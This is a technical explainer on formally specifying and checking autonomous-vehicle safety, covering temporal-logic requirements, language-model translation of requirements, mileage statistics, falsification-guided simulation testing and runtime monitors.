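Local robustness can also be specified without defining a pedestrian, because it only compares the network's answers to similar images. Seshia takes a case in which a slight change makes a classifier label a street sign as a bird house, and asks whether this change can occur in practice, what to make of large pixel changes that leave the scene equivalent, and how the error affects the system containing the network. Dusk raises the second question, because it darkens almost every pixel well beyond the usual limits for robustness while the distance to the obstacle stays the same.

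His alternative, semantic robustness, applies small changes to a description of the scene rather than to the pixels. A program called a renderer turns each description into an image, and the network must give similar answers for similar scenes. For example, engineers could require the estimated gap to change by at most 0.5 m when the obstacle changes colour. These changes are closer to the variation that matters on a road, but the result covers only images the renderer can produce.

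The three substitutes miss different failures:

| Failure of the camera network | Distance requirement, in simulation | Consistency | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates every gap by 5 m | Violated if the car has to stop | Satisfied | Can be satisfied |
| Misses a pedestrian in every frame | Violated if she is in the car's path | Satisfied | Can be satisfied |
| Alternates between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" | Violated only if the car gets too close | Violated | Can be satisfied for each image |
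| Changes its answer after a tiny pixel change | Violated only if a test includes the change and the car gets too close | Violated only if the change occurs in the recording | Violated |

Only the distance requirement responds to the first two failures, and those are the most dangerous for the car in the example.

### Every symbol needs a signal

A temporal logic formula has no meaning for a system until someone defines how to compute each of its symbols. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) connect the symbols to the system with a labelling function, which lists the symbols that are true in each state. They use linear temporal logic (LTL), which is related to STL and has symbols that are either true or false.

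*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) shows that many translation programs don't connect their propositions to what a robot does. Given an order to find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping, they produce "eventually proposition 1, and then eventually proposition 2". The structure is right, but no program can check it on a real robot until someone connects the first proposition to the robot's search for a backpack and the second to a delivery at the loading dock.

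The choice of signal can determine whether the car satisfies its requirement. "Braking" could be the controller's command or the measured deceleration. On a wet road, the command might reach 0.9 while the car slows at only 3 m/s², or 0.375 of the full value. The car then satisfies the formula if "braking" refers to the command and violates it if it refers to the deceleration. Similarly, "gap" could be the true distance or the camera network's estimate.

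#### When one network does everything

In an end-to-end design, a single network maps camera images directly to steering and braking. It outputs no estimated gap or list of objects that a formula could refer to, so the consistency checks cannot be applied. The network may represent the gap in its internal values, but nobody has labelled which ones.

The car can still measure its own speed, acceleration and turning rate, and record every command. This is enough to check requirements such as "the steering angle never changes by more than 5 degrees in 0.1 s" or, if a map provides the limit, "the car stays below the speed limit". Local robustness, the requirement that similar images should lead to similar commands, still applies. The distance requirement can still be checked in a simulator because it doesn't refer to the network. On the road, engineers would need an independent measurement of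 the gap, for example from radar.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes another way to obtain symbols. A separate, pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for images with similar content. Engineers supply example images, and a predicate is true when the current image's embedding is close enough to those of the examples. For the car, photographs of obstacles at close range could define "obstacle near". The resulting formula can still use "always" and "eventually", but its distances are no longer in metres, and its meaning depends on the examples, the cut-off and a second neural network.

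### Where specifications come from

#### Hazard analysis

Engineers list what could go wrong, trace the possible causes, and write a requirement to guard against each. Farrell and colleagues describe this process for a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. The hazards included flying too close to surfaces, hitting mine equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. The engineers' work centred on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land safely after a failure.

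In a second project they describe, engineers used FRET to write 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris. FRET is a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English with an exact meaning in temporal logic. The requirements covered the quality of the sensor data, the choice of grasping point, collisions and grip force. Some that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

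#### Traffic law

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to turn road rules into logic. Researchers have formalised German motorway rules on safe distance and overtaking, and later right-of-way rules for intersections. Formalising an entire traffic code is so laborious that researchers often start with a small part of it.

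Laws also leave room for judgement. A rule may require a "sufficient" distance, which an engineer might interpret as two seconds of travel (40 m at 20 m/s). At that speed, a car 38 m behind another has an STL margin of −2 m. The size of the margin distinguishes a slight breach from a serious one, but it doesn't establish that two seconds is what the law means. Manas and colleagues describe a project in which legal experts help check that such thresholds are defensible.

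Rules can also conflict, for example when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. A rulebook ranks the rules by importance so that the car breaks the less important one, but somebody has to be willing to decide the ranking.

#### Mining from recordings

Seshia also recommends specification mining, in which a program infers formulas from data. A simple version starts with a template, such as "whenever the gap is below c, braking reaches 0.8 within 0.2 s", and finds the largest c for which every recorded drive satisfies the formula. From the first braking run above it would return 32 m, because at that gap the braking reached only 0.6 in time. From the late run it would return 30 m, assuming that braking reaches 0.9 in the following sample, so the inferred rule would allow the late driver's mistake. Mining is useful for finding out what a system normally does, but a person has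 to decide whether that behavior is safe.

#### Translation by language models

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) notes that most industrial requirements are written in ordinary language. Translating them into formal specifications by hand is slow and error-prone, but large language models can do much of this work. In the table below, "specialised model" means a small model that was trained for the task and runs on local hardware.

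| Task | Claude | GPT | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL: robot instructions with numbered places and objects | 91.0% (Opus 5.5) | 88.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 80.0% |
| LTL: formula structures absent from the training data | 74.0% (Opus 5.5) | 73.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | 66.3% |
| LTL: commands for a mine rover | 97.2% (Opus 5.5) | 96.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | 95.4% |
| STL: DeepSTL, an older benchmark | 66.0% (Opus 4.7) | 51.5% (GPT-5.4) | 81.4% |
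| STL: about 200 requirements written by people | 53% (Opus 4.7) | | 54% |

The LTL results are from Schön and colleagues, who count a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula. The STL results are from Ye and colleagues, who used earlier models and a stricter comparison that can reject some equivalent formulas. Because of these differences, the two sets of results don't show how much harder STL is. But strict comparison doesn't explain all the errors. On another of their benchmarks, automatic comparison accepted 26% of the formulas Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from English requirements. When people checked 100 cases by meaning, they still accepted only 53%.

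A translator can make more mistakes with STL because it contains quantities. "Within half an hour" has to become 1,800 seconds, and 10,000 feet has to become 3,048 metres. "Rises above 31" may mean that a value is above 31 or that it crosses 31. Ye and colleagues found that general models often invented operators, converted numbers wrongly or chose the wrong signal, while their own model's errors mainly involved ambiguous events and predicate names.

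The model of Schön and colleagues is designed to output only valid formulas. It does this by either answering fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, or filling in a formula symbol by symbol. But a valid formula may still have the wrong meaning, and the version with fixed questions can't produce any formula that its designers did not anticipate.

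Benchmarks may also omit the step of linking a formula's symbols to the system's signals. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that translators handled logical structure well but struggled to connect symbols to a particular system. English and colleagues later trained a model for this step and reached up to 95.5% accuracy on complete translations, 1.4 times the best earlier result. At that rate, about one formula in 22 is still wrong, and the mistake may be hard to see. Ferrando concludes that formulas from language models need formal validation before anyone relies on them.

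### How a formula goes wrong

Human authors make mistakes too, and the braking requirement contains several.

**The requirement's condition may never arise.** Suppose the brakes have failed completely, but the gap never falls below 60 m during the drive. The requirement never applies, so the car satisfies it with a margin of (60 − 31) ÷ 10 = 2.9, while the car that braked in time scored only 0.1. A high margin can therefore mean that a test was irrelevant, so a test report should include how often the condition held. The same happens if the gap is estimated by a camera network that overestimates it.

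**Its thresholds are arbitrary.** A car can satisfy the formula throughout, with its braking threshold of 0.8, and still hit the obstacle. Suppose the car does not brake for 0.2 s after the gap reaches 31 m, and then brakes steadily at 0.8, or 6.4 m/s². It covers 4 m before braking and needs another 31.25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. With the same delay, stopping within 31 m takes a braking value of at least 0.93. Alternatively, the requirement could apply from 36 m.

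Those numbers come from physics, but the 0.8, 0.7 and 30% in the detector checks can't be calculated that way. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a research project description, raises the questions of how many frames a system may misclassify an object for, and how long it should track one that is hidden from view. The answers depend on what the car does with the information. At 25 frames per second, ten misclassified frames last 0.4 s, in which the car travels 8 m.

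A threshold can also be too strict. Hekmatnejad and colleagues began with a rule that the detector's confidence in an object must not fall by more than 10% within two seconds unless the frame rate drops. If the confidence is 0.7, then 0.9, then 0.64, the fall from 0.9 violates the rule. They considered this too strict, so they compared later frames only with the object's first frame. The sequence now passes because 0.64 is within 10% of 0.7. But the revised rule also allows the fall from 0.9 to 0.64, a loss of more than a quarter of the detector's confidence between two frames.

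**A specification may omit a hazard.** The braking formula requires a braking value of at least 0.8 at some moment in each 0.2 s window, but doesn't require the car to keep braking. A car that brakes at 0.9 in one sample out of every three satisfies it with a margin of 0.1, the same as the car that braked in time. Its average deceleration is 2.4 m/s², so it would need about 83 m to stop. Requiring the car to reach at least 0.93 within 0.2 s, and to stay at or above that value until it stops, would rule this out.

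The formula also allows unnecessary braking. A car that brakes fully for a shadow when the motorway ahead is empty satisfies it with a margin of at least 0.2, even though the driver behind may have no time to react. That hazard needs a separate requirement.

Engineers can find such mistakes by running a formula on recordings whose correct verdict they know. The benchmark of English and Walker includes example runs for this purpose. For the braking formula, a useful set would include the late run, the pulsed braking and the stop for a shadow. The original formula rejects only the first. Engineers have to think of the other two before they can add them, so this check is only as thorough as their hazard analysis.

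## What does a formal specification add to testing?

A test record with no failures puts an upper limit on a car's failure rate. For rare failures, getting that limit low enough takes more driving than a manufacturer can do before a release. Engineers therefore want to learn more from each test, and a formal specification helps by letting them judge results automatically and direct the search toward tests that fail.

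### What failure-free driving can show

Suppose a car fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with confidence 1 − α, this chance must be at most α, so that a car with that failure rate would rarely produce such a clean record:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ p

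The last step works because −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the number of trials is roughly 3/p. Ruling out a collision rate of 1 in 100 approaches therefore takes about 300 approaches without a collision.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this rule to miles of driving. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile:

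2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles.

The 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody dies during the test. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. A stricter target also requires more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets its target at half of an assumed human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, doubles the required mileage as a safety factor, and gets 844 million failure-free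 miles.

### A fleet that has almost driven the distance

When Kalra and Paddock did their calculation, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is almost exactly the required distance, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths.

Deciding what counts as a failure is one difficulty. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. The human rate of 1.09 includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes too. A fleet with the human death rate would average only about three deaths over this distance, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions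 de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Waymo instead combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives it more events to compare. It reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. That is strong evidence about this category, though Waymo made the comparison itself. Clubic also describes a study by an insurers' research institute, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million Waymo miles.

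The formula also assumes that the software does not change. Waymo approves each software release separately, so its total combines the records of many versions. A new version may fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly speaking its count starts at zero. Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence if they can show that an update did not affect the relevant behaviour, but that is difficult when the update retrains a neural network.

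Finally, the roads must be representative. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities in its comparison get little or no snow. The 271 million miles driven there therefore support claims about city streets in mild climates, but not about how the cars would handle a snowy freeway.

### What simulation can and cannot relieve

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), a paper on generating driving tests, justifies using a simulator on the usual grounds that exhaustive tests on real roads are costly, impractical and dangerous. Simulated collisions hurt nobody, and many computers can run tests at once. Engineers can also repeat all the tests after every software update, which makes the assumption of unchanged software much easier to meet.

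Testers can skip the uneventful miles and simulate only approaches to an obstacle. To rule out a collision rate of one in 10,000 approaches, they need 30,000 runs without a collision. At 30 seconds each, that takes one computer about ten days. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 million would take 300 million runs, or about three and a half months on 1,000 computers.

But the result applies only to the simulated approaches. Suppose the camera network fails when sunlight reflects off a wet road, and the simulator can't reproduce that reflection. The car's real failure rate then has two parts, one from conditions the simulator can reproduce and one from conditions it can't. More simulated runs without a failure lower the limit on the first part only, because they never test conditions like the reflection.

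### A judge and a guide

Each of the 30,000 runs also needs a verdict. A program can provide it by checking the run's recording against the specification, so nobody has to watch the videos. Testers can apply the same formula to simulated and real tests, so the results are comparable.

A specification can also help choose the next test. A falling margin means the tests are getting closer to a violation, and falsification uses the margin to search for violations automatically.

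Suppose engineers give the car from the example a 5 m buffer, so that the controller brakes when the estimated gap is 36 m instead of 31 m. They require the true gap to stay above 2 m. With a correct estimate the car stops 5 m from the obstacle, and each metre of overestimation takes 1 m off that distance. The engineers don't know which conditions make the network overestimate, so they let the search vary the height of the sun and the brightness of the obstacle, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Falsification then repeats four steps:

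1. The search program chooses a value for each scenario parameter, here the sun and the brightness.
2. The simulator draws the camera image, the network estimates the gap, the controller responds, and the simulator moves the car. This continues until the car stops or hits the obstacle.
3. A monitor computes the margin from the true gap, which the simulator knows.
4. The search program uses the margins so far to choose the next values. It ends when a margin is negative or the time runs out.

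The numbers below are invented to show how such a search might go.

| Run | Sun above horizon | Brightness | Overestimate (m) | Smallest gap (m) | Margin (m) | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40° | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 | Tries a lower sun |
| 2 | 20° | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Keeps it and tries a darker obstacle |
| 3 | 20° | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 | Goes back and tries a brighter one |
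| 4 | 20° | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | Keeps it and lowers the sun again |
| 5 | 10° | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | Keeps it and brightens the obstacle again |
| 6 | 10° | 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | Reports a violation |

If each run returned only a yes or no, the first five results would all be "satisfied" and would not guide the search toward a low sun. The search also doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it can test networks far too large for the verification tools, including a single network that does all the driving.

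Real search programs use more refined rules than this one. *VERIFAI* distinguishes active samplers, which learn from earlier runs, from passive ones, which don't. One active method, cross-entropy sampling, draws a batch of tests, picks those with the lowest margins, and makes similar tests more likely in the next batch. Another, Bayesian optimisation, statistically estimates the margins of tests it hasn't run and tries those whose estimates are either low or very uncertain. Passive methods include random sampling and Halton sequences, which spread tests evenly over the possible values.

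### Writing down the scenario

A search needs a sensible set of situations to choose from. Random pixels almost never form a picture of a road. Random positions for cars are little better, because many of the cars would overlap or face sideways. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* distinguishes four levels of detail for describing a scenario. For the car they might look like this:

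- **Functional:** a car approaches a stationary obstacle.
- **Abstract:** the obstacle is in the car's lane, ahead of it and in view.
- **Logical:** the obstacle is 60 to 120 m ahead, and the sun is 0 to 60° above the horizon.
- **Concrete:** the obstacle is 83 m ahead, and the sun is at 12°.

A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, but scenario languages let engineers write a more general description from which a program generates them. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes one such language, Scenic. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over how people and vehicles behave in them. The language has built-in terms for geometry, such as placing a car in a lane, and engineers can add conditions that every scene must meet. In one of the paper's programs, each test draws new values for when a pedestrian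 starts to cross (7 to 15 seconds after the car sets off), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds).

*VERIFAI* presents a toolkit of the same name that connects a Scenic program to a simulator, a monitor and a choice of samplers. The toolkit stores each violation in a table with the scene's parameters, so that engineers can look for patterns. In one test, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes at 15 m. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

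A person writing tests might easily overlook this kind of failure, since few people would think of the colour of the vehicle behind the cones. Colour wasn't in the specification either, which only required the car to keep its distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes.

The failures can also help improve the network. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes tests in which TaxiNet, a system that steers an aircraft on the ground using a camera and a neural network, performed poorly at certain times of day. The researchers generated a new training set of the same size that covered the day better. Retraining on it removed this failure and improved performance overall.

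### From the simulator to a test track

A failure in a simulator matters only if something similar can happen in reality. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this with a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo. They built a detailed digital copy of part of a test track in California and used the hesitating pedestrian from the Scenic program above. The car turned right at an intersection while the pedestrian crossed, and the specification required their centres to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

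They ran 1,294 simulated tests, and about 2% violated the specification. From these they chose seven cases: two failures, three passes with parameters close to those of failures, and two passes with parameters close only to those of other passes. They then ran each case several times on the track with a dummy pedestrian, 23 runs in all.

| Test case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Violations on the track |
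|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures violated the specification (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in one of those five. Fourteen of the 15 runs based on simulated passes satisfied it (93.3%). So the simulator was useful for choosing track tests, but the eight failure-based runs repeat only two cases. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% would be about 24% to 91%.

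The simulated margin was a poor guide to what happened on the track. In simulation, the car kept a greater distance in the third marginal case than in the first safe case, but the third marginal case produced a violation on the track. The 2.5 m threshold was also crude because it was measured from the car's centre. The front of the car is 2.1 m from the centre and the side is 0.95 m, so a pedestrian 2.4 m from the centre may be almost touching the bumper or well clear of the door, and some violations were therefore not near-collisions.

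Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and attributed four of the six violations to planning failures in which the car alternated between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. In the run that ended in a collision, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A test of the perception network alone would probably have missed the planning failures, but the distance requirement covered all six violations.

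They repeated four of the track runs in simulation, five times each, using the parameters they had measured, to measure the difference between track and simulator. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight slope. The five repetitions also differed, even though the simulator was deterministic, because Apollo or its connection to the simulator did not always behave the same way. A search can therefore get a different margin each time it runs the same test.

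The experiment used software from January 2019, so its percentages don't describe current cars or simulators. But it shows how to check a simulator by choosing simulated tests that failed and others that passed, repeating them in the real world, and counting how many results agree.

### Does guided search beat random testing?

In the track experiment, Fremont and colleagues drew the 1,294 simulated tests from the Scenic program without using the margins to guide the search. This works well enough when 2% of tests fail, because a random search then finds its first failure after 50 runs on average.

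They used the simulated results, including the margins, to choose the track tests, which probably saved a lot of work. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and another half-day was enough for only about 25 runs. If 2% of random tests also failed on the track, 25 random runs would have a 40% chance of including a violation. The eight runs based on simulated failures produced five violations.

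*VERIFAI* reports that active samplers found failures efficiently, but doesn't give the number of runs that random sampling needed for the same task. In another experiment, a neural network balancing a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 tests. The sampling was guided by a score according to the text but random according to the caption, so this result doesn't show whether active sampling is more efficient than random sampling either.

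In theory, the benefit depends on how the margin changes near a failure. Suppose only a thousandth of one parameter's range leads to a violation. Random testing needs 1,000 runs on average to find it. If the margin falls steadily towards the violation from both sides, a standard search that discards 38% of the remaining range with each run needs about 15. But if the margin stays flat until just before the violation, it doesn't indicate which part of the range to discard, so the search does no better than random testing. The search can do worse if it converges on a low but safe margin elsewhere. A neural network can produce both patterns. Its error may grow gradually as the light fades, for example, but change abruptly when an object is a particular colour.

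### Why a failed search proves nothing

A random search that finds no violation supports a statistical claim. If all 1,294 simulated tests had passed, Fremont and colleagues could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.24% of tests drawn from that scenario would fail. A guided search doesn't support such a claim, because each test depends on the earlier ones and most of them may cluster in one small area. In the invented search above, the program moved towards a low sun in its second run. If the network also failed for an orange obstacle at midday, this search would not have found that failure, however long it ran.

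A search also can't find a failure in rain if the scenario doesn't include rain, or report a hazard that the specification omits.

The failures a guided search finds don't give a real-world failure rate, because the search is designed to find bad conditions. Suppose that a low sun and a bright obstacle coincide in one of every 10,000 real approaches, and that the car fails in half of those cases and no others. The true failure rate is then 1 in 20,000. If the search spends 6,000 of its 10,000 runs on these conditions, it will report about 3,000 failures, or 30%. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each result by how common its conditions are on real roads, but few manufacturers could say how often a low sun and a bright obstacle coincide.

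Random sampling has the same problem if the scenario isn't realistic. The 2% in the track experiment applies to pedestrians who always hesitate and whose delays are spread evenly between 7 and 15 seconds, so it isn't an estimate of how many real pedestrian crossings would be unsafe.

### When the camera images are artificial

In a simulator, a neural network that processes camera images receives computer graphics, which differ from photographs in almost every pixel. Networks can be sensitive to small changes, so simulated tests can mislead engineers. The network may fail on a simulated image because of an unnatural texture or shadow, and engineers then spend time fixing a problem that doesn't exist on the road. More dangerously, the network may do well on clean simulated images but fail when a real lens is dirty or the sun shines straight into it.

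Fremont and colleagues mention rendering and the simulator's lower density of lidar points as possible causes of the differences they saw. Their results provide little evidence about cameras, because Apollo's networks detected obstacles from lidar data. The failure with the orange vehicle in *VERIFAI* involved camera images, but they came from a simulator. Testing whether it also occurs in the real world would require photographs of real cones in front of a real orange vehicle.

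Engineers can check a renderer by photographing a scene, measuring the true gap with a laser, recreating the scene in the simulator, and giving both images to the network. Suppose the true gap is 26 m, and the network estimates 26 m from the simulated image but 31 m from the photograph. The error that causes the collision in the example is then missing from the simulation, so every margin computed for that kind of scene is 5 m too optimistic.

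## What can a run-time monitor detect, and when?

A simulated test can miss a reflection that makes the camera network fail on a real road. A run-time monitor checks the actual drive against the specification, in whatever light and weather the car meets. It needs only a stream of signals, such as the estimated gap and the braking value, and no model of the network. Luckcuck lists run-time checks among the ways to compensate for components that are difficult to analyse. Their main weakness is timing, because a monitor only has data from the drive so far.

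### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor receives events or samples one at a time, stores a little information about the earlier ones, and gives a verdict after each new one. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, describe the three standard verdicts, which depend on how the record so far could continue:

- **True:** every possible continuation satisfies the formula.
- **False:** every possible continuation violates it.
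- **Not yet known:** some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

A program can build a monitor automatically from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). It first constructs two state machines. One tracks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the formula, and the other tracks whether any could still violate it. The program then merges them into a single machine and attaches a verdict to each state. The machine for "the car eventually stops" has two states. It starts in "not yet known", moves to "true" when the car stops, and stays there. During the drive, the monitor only has to store its current state.

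A monitor for signal temporal logic (STL) also has to track deadlines. For example, the braking requirement is that whenever the gap is below 31 m, braking reaches 0.8 within 0.2 s. A sample is "pending" if its gap is below 31 m and braking has not reached 0.8 since. The monitor needs to store only the time of the oldest pending sample. Once braking reaches 0.8, no sample is pending. If a sample is still pending after 0.2 s, the car has violated the requirement.

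The table follows the run in which the car brakes too late.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Braking | Oldest waiting sample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 36 | 0 | none | not yet known |
| 0.1 | 34 | 0 | none | not yet known |
| 0.2 | 32 | 0 | none | not yet known |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 0.3 s | not yet known |
| 0.4 | 28 | 0.2 | 0.3 s | not yet known |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0.6 | 0.3 s | false |

The violation becomes certain at 0.5 s, and the verdict stays the same even if the car then brakes fully and stops. One sample earlier, the car could still have met the requirement by braking at 0.8 in time.

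In the run where the car brakes in time, braking reaches 0.9 at 0.5 s and no sample is still pending. The verdict is still "not yet known", because the car could release the brakes a moment later. The verdict can become "true" only when the drive ends.

A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict earlier by using knowledge about the system. Suppose braking can't increase by more than 0.4 between samples. In the late run, braking is 0.2 at 0.4 s, so it can't exceed 0.6 at the deadline, and the violation is certain one sample before the deadline. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines an LTL monitor with a model of the events the system may produce. In one test run, the monitor reported a violation at the 13th event instead of the 15th. In another, it gave no advance notice.

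### Which requirements can a monitor decide?

A monitor can detect late braking because the requirement has a deadline. Without the 0.2 s limit, a car that never brakes would never get the verdict "false", since it might still brake later. The form of a requirement determines what a finite record can establish:

| Requirement | Can a record prove a violation? | Can a record prove satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
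| The gap is always greater than zero | Yes | No |
| The car eventually stops | No | Yes |
| The car stops within 10 s | Yes | Yes |
| A rover returns to tank 1 again and again, forever | No | No |

Most monitors check safety properties, such as the requirement in the first row. A single violation is enough to show that a system has failed such a requirement, but no period without violations, however long, can confirm that the system will meet it indefinitely.

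The last row comes from Ferrando and Cardoso's example of a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Any record of its patrol could be followed by another visit to the tank or by none, so the monitor would report "not yet known" forever while using memory and processor time, which can be scarce on a robot. If the requirement were a visit every ten minutes, a monitor could detect a missed one.

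### Keeping the part that works

A monitor can decide some formulas on some records but not on others. One of the rover's requirements starts with low radiation and then branches. If the rover measures high radiation, it must eventually move to a decontamination zone. If it measures medium radiation, it must keep inspecting the tanks forever. Engineers would usually discard this formula because no monitor can reach a verdict after a medium reading.

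Ferrando and Cardoso keep the formula and add a fourth verdict, "give up". Their program examines every "not yet known" state and checks whether any sequence of events leads from it to "true" or "false". If none does, the program relabels the state. The result is a partial monitor:

- While radiation is low, the verdict is "not yet known".
- After a high reading, it stays "not yet known" until the rover receives the command to move to decontamination, and then becomes "true".
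- After a medium reading, it is "give up".
- If any other event ends the low-radiation phase, it is "false".

The fourth verdict lets operators see when monitoring has effectively ended, and the robot can then reuse the monitor's memory. But the partial monitor still can't raise an alarm about the most obvious danger, which is that the rover stays in high radiation. However long it stays there, it never violates "eventually move to decontamination", so the verdict remains "not yet known". A time limit would probably help this rover more than the fourth verdict does.

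### What monitoring costs

If every operator in a formula has a time limit, the monitor needs only a limited stretch of the record, whose length is found by adding up the nested limits. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses the requirement that a simulated car that drifts too far from the centre of its lane must, within 5 s, begin a 5-second phase close to the centre. Checking this requirement at one moment therefore takes 10 s of data. At 100 samples per second, that is 1,001 values, or about 8 kilobytes at 8 bytes each.

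Computing a margin takes more work than computing a yes-or-no verdict, because the monitor has to find the largest or smallest value in a moving time window. To track the largest value without searching the whole window after each sample, the monitor can discard any stored value that is older and smaller than the newest one, since that value can never be the largest again. Each value is then added and removed only once, so the average work per sample doesn't grow with the length of the window.

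Most of the computation for an LTL monitor happens in advance, when the monitor is built from the formula. In the worst case, the number of states grows like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, which is 65,536 for length 4 and over 4 billion for length 5. Ferrando and Cardoso consider this less of a limitation in practice because formulas are usually short. Once the monitor is built, it processes each event with a single state transition.

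Prediction adds to the monitor's running time. *Predictive Varanus* reports an average of 1.84 ms per event over 27 runs. Checking events against the model took 0.19 ms of this, and the predictive monitor took most of the rest. For a car that produces ten samples per second, 1.84 ms is less than 2% of the time between samples, but at 1,000 samples per second the monitor would fall behind.

### A correct verdict can come too late

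Suppose the car in the table never brakes. The verdict still becomes "false" at 0.5 s, when the gap is 26 m. If the alarm triggers full braking, the car still hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, as in the original collision, where the controller also ordered braking at 26 m. The alarm makes the collision less severe, but to prevent it, the alarm would have to come at least 0.25 s earlier, when the gap is still 31 m.

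Rewriting the requirement to refer to the past doesn't make detection any earlier. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses such formulas because a monitor can evaluate them at any moment from a finite history. The braking requirement would become "if, 0.2 s ago, the gap was below 31 m, then braking has reached 0.8 since". The monitor can evaluate this at every sample, but each result concerns the situation 0.2 s earlier, so it still detects the late run's failure at 0.5 s.

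A simple remedy is to make the requirement stricter, for example by applying it from 37 m. The car travels 2 m between samples, so the first sample below 37 m is at 35 m or more. The deadline comes 0.2 s and 4 m later, so the gap is still at least 31 m when the alarm sounds. But the monitor then also raises an alarm for a car that brakes fully at 32 m and stops safely.

### Warning before the violation

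A predictive monitor instead forecasts the rest of the run and checks the formula on the forecast. Forecasts can be wrong, so it also needs a limit on their error. Lindemann and colleagues obtain one by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into an error bound with a stated coverage probability. Their direct method has four steps:

1. Train a program on recorded runs to forecast the system's next states.
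2. Apply it to separate calibration runs, and record how much the forecast margin exceeds the true margin in each.
3. From these errors, compute a bound that the error in a new run will stay within with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
4. During operation, subtract the bound from the forecast margin. If the result is positive, the formula will hold with at least the chosen probability. Otherwise, give a warning.

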